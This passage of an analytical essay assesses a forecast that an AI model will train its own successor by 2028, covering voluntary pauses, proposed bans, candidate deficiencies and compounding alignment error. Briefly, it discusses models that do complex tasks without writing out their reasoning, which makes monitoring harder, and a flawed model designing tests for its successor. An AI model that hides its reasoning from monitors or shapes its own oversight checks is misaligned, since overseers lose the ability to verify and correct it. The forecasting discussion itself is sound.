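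If a developer lost six weeks in every half-year to pauses like these, it would lose close to six months by the end of 2028, enough to lower Clark's 60% to 45%. A 20% chance of a deficiency would then rise to only 36% after a miss (0.20 ÷ 0.55). The actual loss is probably smaller, because OpenAI kept some training going during its August slowdown and other developers did not stop.

Between OpenAI's two pauses, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that recursive self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". He would let companies continue training models, but wants them to take enough time to make each one safe and wants outside evaluators to confirm that they have. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well. Even one extra year would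 move everything Clark expects in 2028 to 2029, leaving a 30% chance by his deadline. Altman promised to adopt one of Amodei's proposals, giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right", according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026).

Anthropic's steps since then have been more modest. At the end of November it postponed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January. It also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

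Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait absurdly short. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days total 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days total 12 to 18 months. The real delays would be shorter because researchers could keep using the previous model during each wait. Anthropic's rule might therefore explain a miss by a few weeks, but only something like the longer waits would explain a miss by a year.

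Some members of Congress want to go much further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. In November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Neither ban is law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks for "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" but considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. Condon reports that President Trump, whose term lasts until January 2029, has ruled out "putting on brakes". A ban before Clark's deadline would therefore need Trump's agreement or two-thirds majorities in both chambers to override a veto. Voluntary delays seem more likely.

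Companies could also use restraint as an excuse. When OpenAI announced its August pause, some people online asked whether "paused for safety" would become the standard explanation for training runs that had gone badly, and 刘 notes that outsiders can hardly tell a safety pause from a failed run. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei called for a slowdown when his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A leader may gain from a slower race, so the call alone is weak evidence that Anthropic would hold itself back. Postponing its own next model is better evidence, because a delay gives rivals time to catch up. Amodei, quoted by Constantin, calls six weeks "very substantial" when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart.

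If a company says it paused a run out of restraint, the order of events would help to show whether that was the real reason or an excuse. Outside evaluators working at the company could record how the run was going on the day managers stopped it. If restraint caused the miss, a less cautious rival with similar chips should have got further. If that rival also failed, a deficiency becomes a more likely explanation.

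Restraint and deficiency can also be hard to separate in principle. OpenAI's Pachocki expects progress to depend increasingly on developers' confidence in their monitoring, which is getting harder as models learn to do complex tasks without writing out their reasoning, according to Kahn. Suppose that in 2028 a model could do all the research, but the company that built it does not dare leave it unsupervised. The company would be holding back because the paradigm produces models that people cannot check, which is a serious deficiency, though not one of ability. This would not count as a miss under Clark's closing wording, which requires only that a model be able to train its successor.

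### Which deficiency?

Clark doesn't say what the deficiency would be. His doubts about creativity suggest a lack of research taste, but there are other possibilities, and each should show up differently in the data.

One possible obstacle is that models don't learn continually from experience. A developer normally fixes a model's internal settings when training ends. An agent can keep notes after that, but it does not grow more skilled over months on a project as an employee does. If this were the obstacle, agents would match people in the first days of a project and fall further behind every month, and they would be no quicker on their tenth similar project than on their first. The agents' gains in METR's speedrun levelled off early, which fits this pattern, but the agents may instead have run out of ideas.

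Models also need far more examples than people do to learn something new. A company can generate millions of coding problems, but full-scale training runs will always be few, so this weakness would do the most harm at the frontier. Models would score well on familiar kinds of problems and much worse on unfamiliar ones, and the gap would be just as large in bigger models.

If models lacked research taste, they would run more experiments each year without a larger share of them succeeding. So far the trend is in the other direction. Newer models did better in Anthropic's test of research decisions, and METR now judges evaluations designed by models more favorably than it used to.

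The last possible explanation for a miss is slow progress on work whose results are hard to check. A widening gap between benchmark scores and performance on staff's own messy tasks would suggest this. Naam's figures are some evidence of such a gap, since OpenAI's internal time horizon has grown much more slowly than METR's, but they cover only a few months.

In every case, the rate of improvement matters more than the current score. If a model scores 60 where people score 90, and gains 10 points a year, the delay is three years. But if scores have stayed at 60 for three generations of models while training compute rose tenfold, the models probably have a deficiency that scale will not fix. Testing Clark's claim in 2029 will require several years of scores from the same tests, and companies would have to keep publishing them.

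A real deficiency might still be smaller than "fundamental" suggests. Clark's examples of paradigm-shifting ideas are the transformer and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. Mixture-of-experts made models cheaper to run and train, but developers went on pretraining large networks much as before. If the missing invention were of similar size, people might supply it within a year or two, perhaps with AI doing most of the work. Progress could also continue while they looked for it. METR's central estimate is that Anthropic doubled its pace while people still chose the research.

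### What a success would leave unproved

If a model does train a better successor by the end of 2028, that will prove the step is possible once, but not that the successor can do the same. Suppose the first successor gains 4 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index and each later one gains 70% as much as the one before. Even if the series never ended, the gains would total 4 ÷ (1 − 0.7), or about 13 points, less than Anthropic's models used to gain in a year with people in charge. The process could also break down by chance. If each generation has an 80% chance of producing a better one, the chance of five successes in a row is only 33%.

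Clark worries more about safety than about capability when models repeatedly train their successors. He calculates that if a method for keeping models aligned with human intentions is 99.9% accurate in each generation, it is about 95% accurate after 50 generations and about 61% after 500. This assumes that errors accumulate independently and that nobody corrects them. Careful checks between generations would keep accuracy higher, but errors could build up faster if a flawed model designed the tests for the next one.

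A success would not show that the paradigm has no deficiencies either. A model with poor research taste might succeed by spending ten times as much on experiments as people would. Or a model might succeed by inventing what the paradigm lacked, in which case the old methods were deficient but still good enough to find their replacement.
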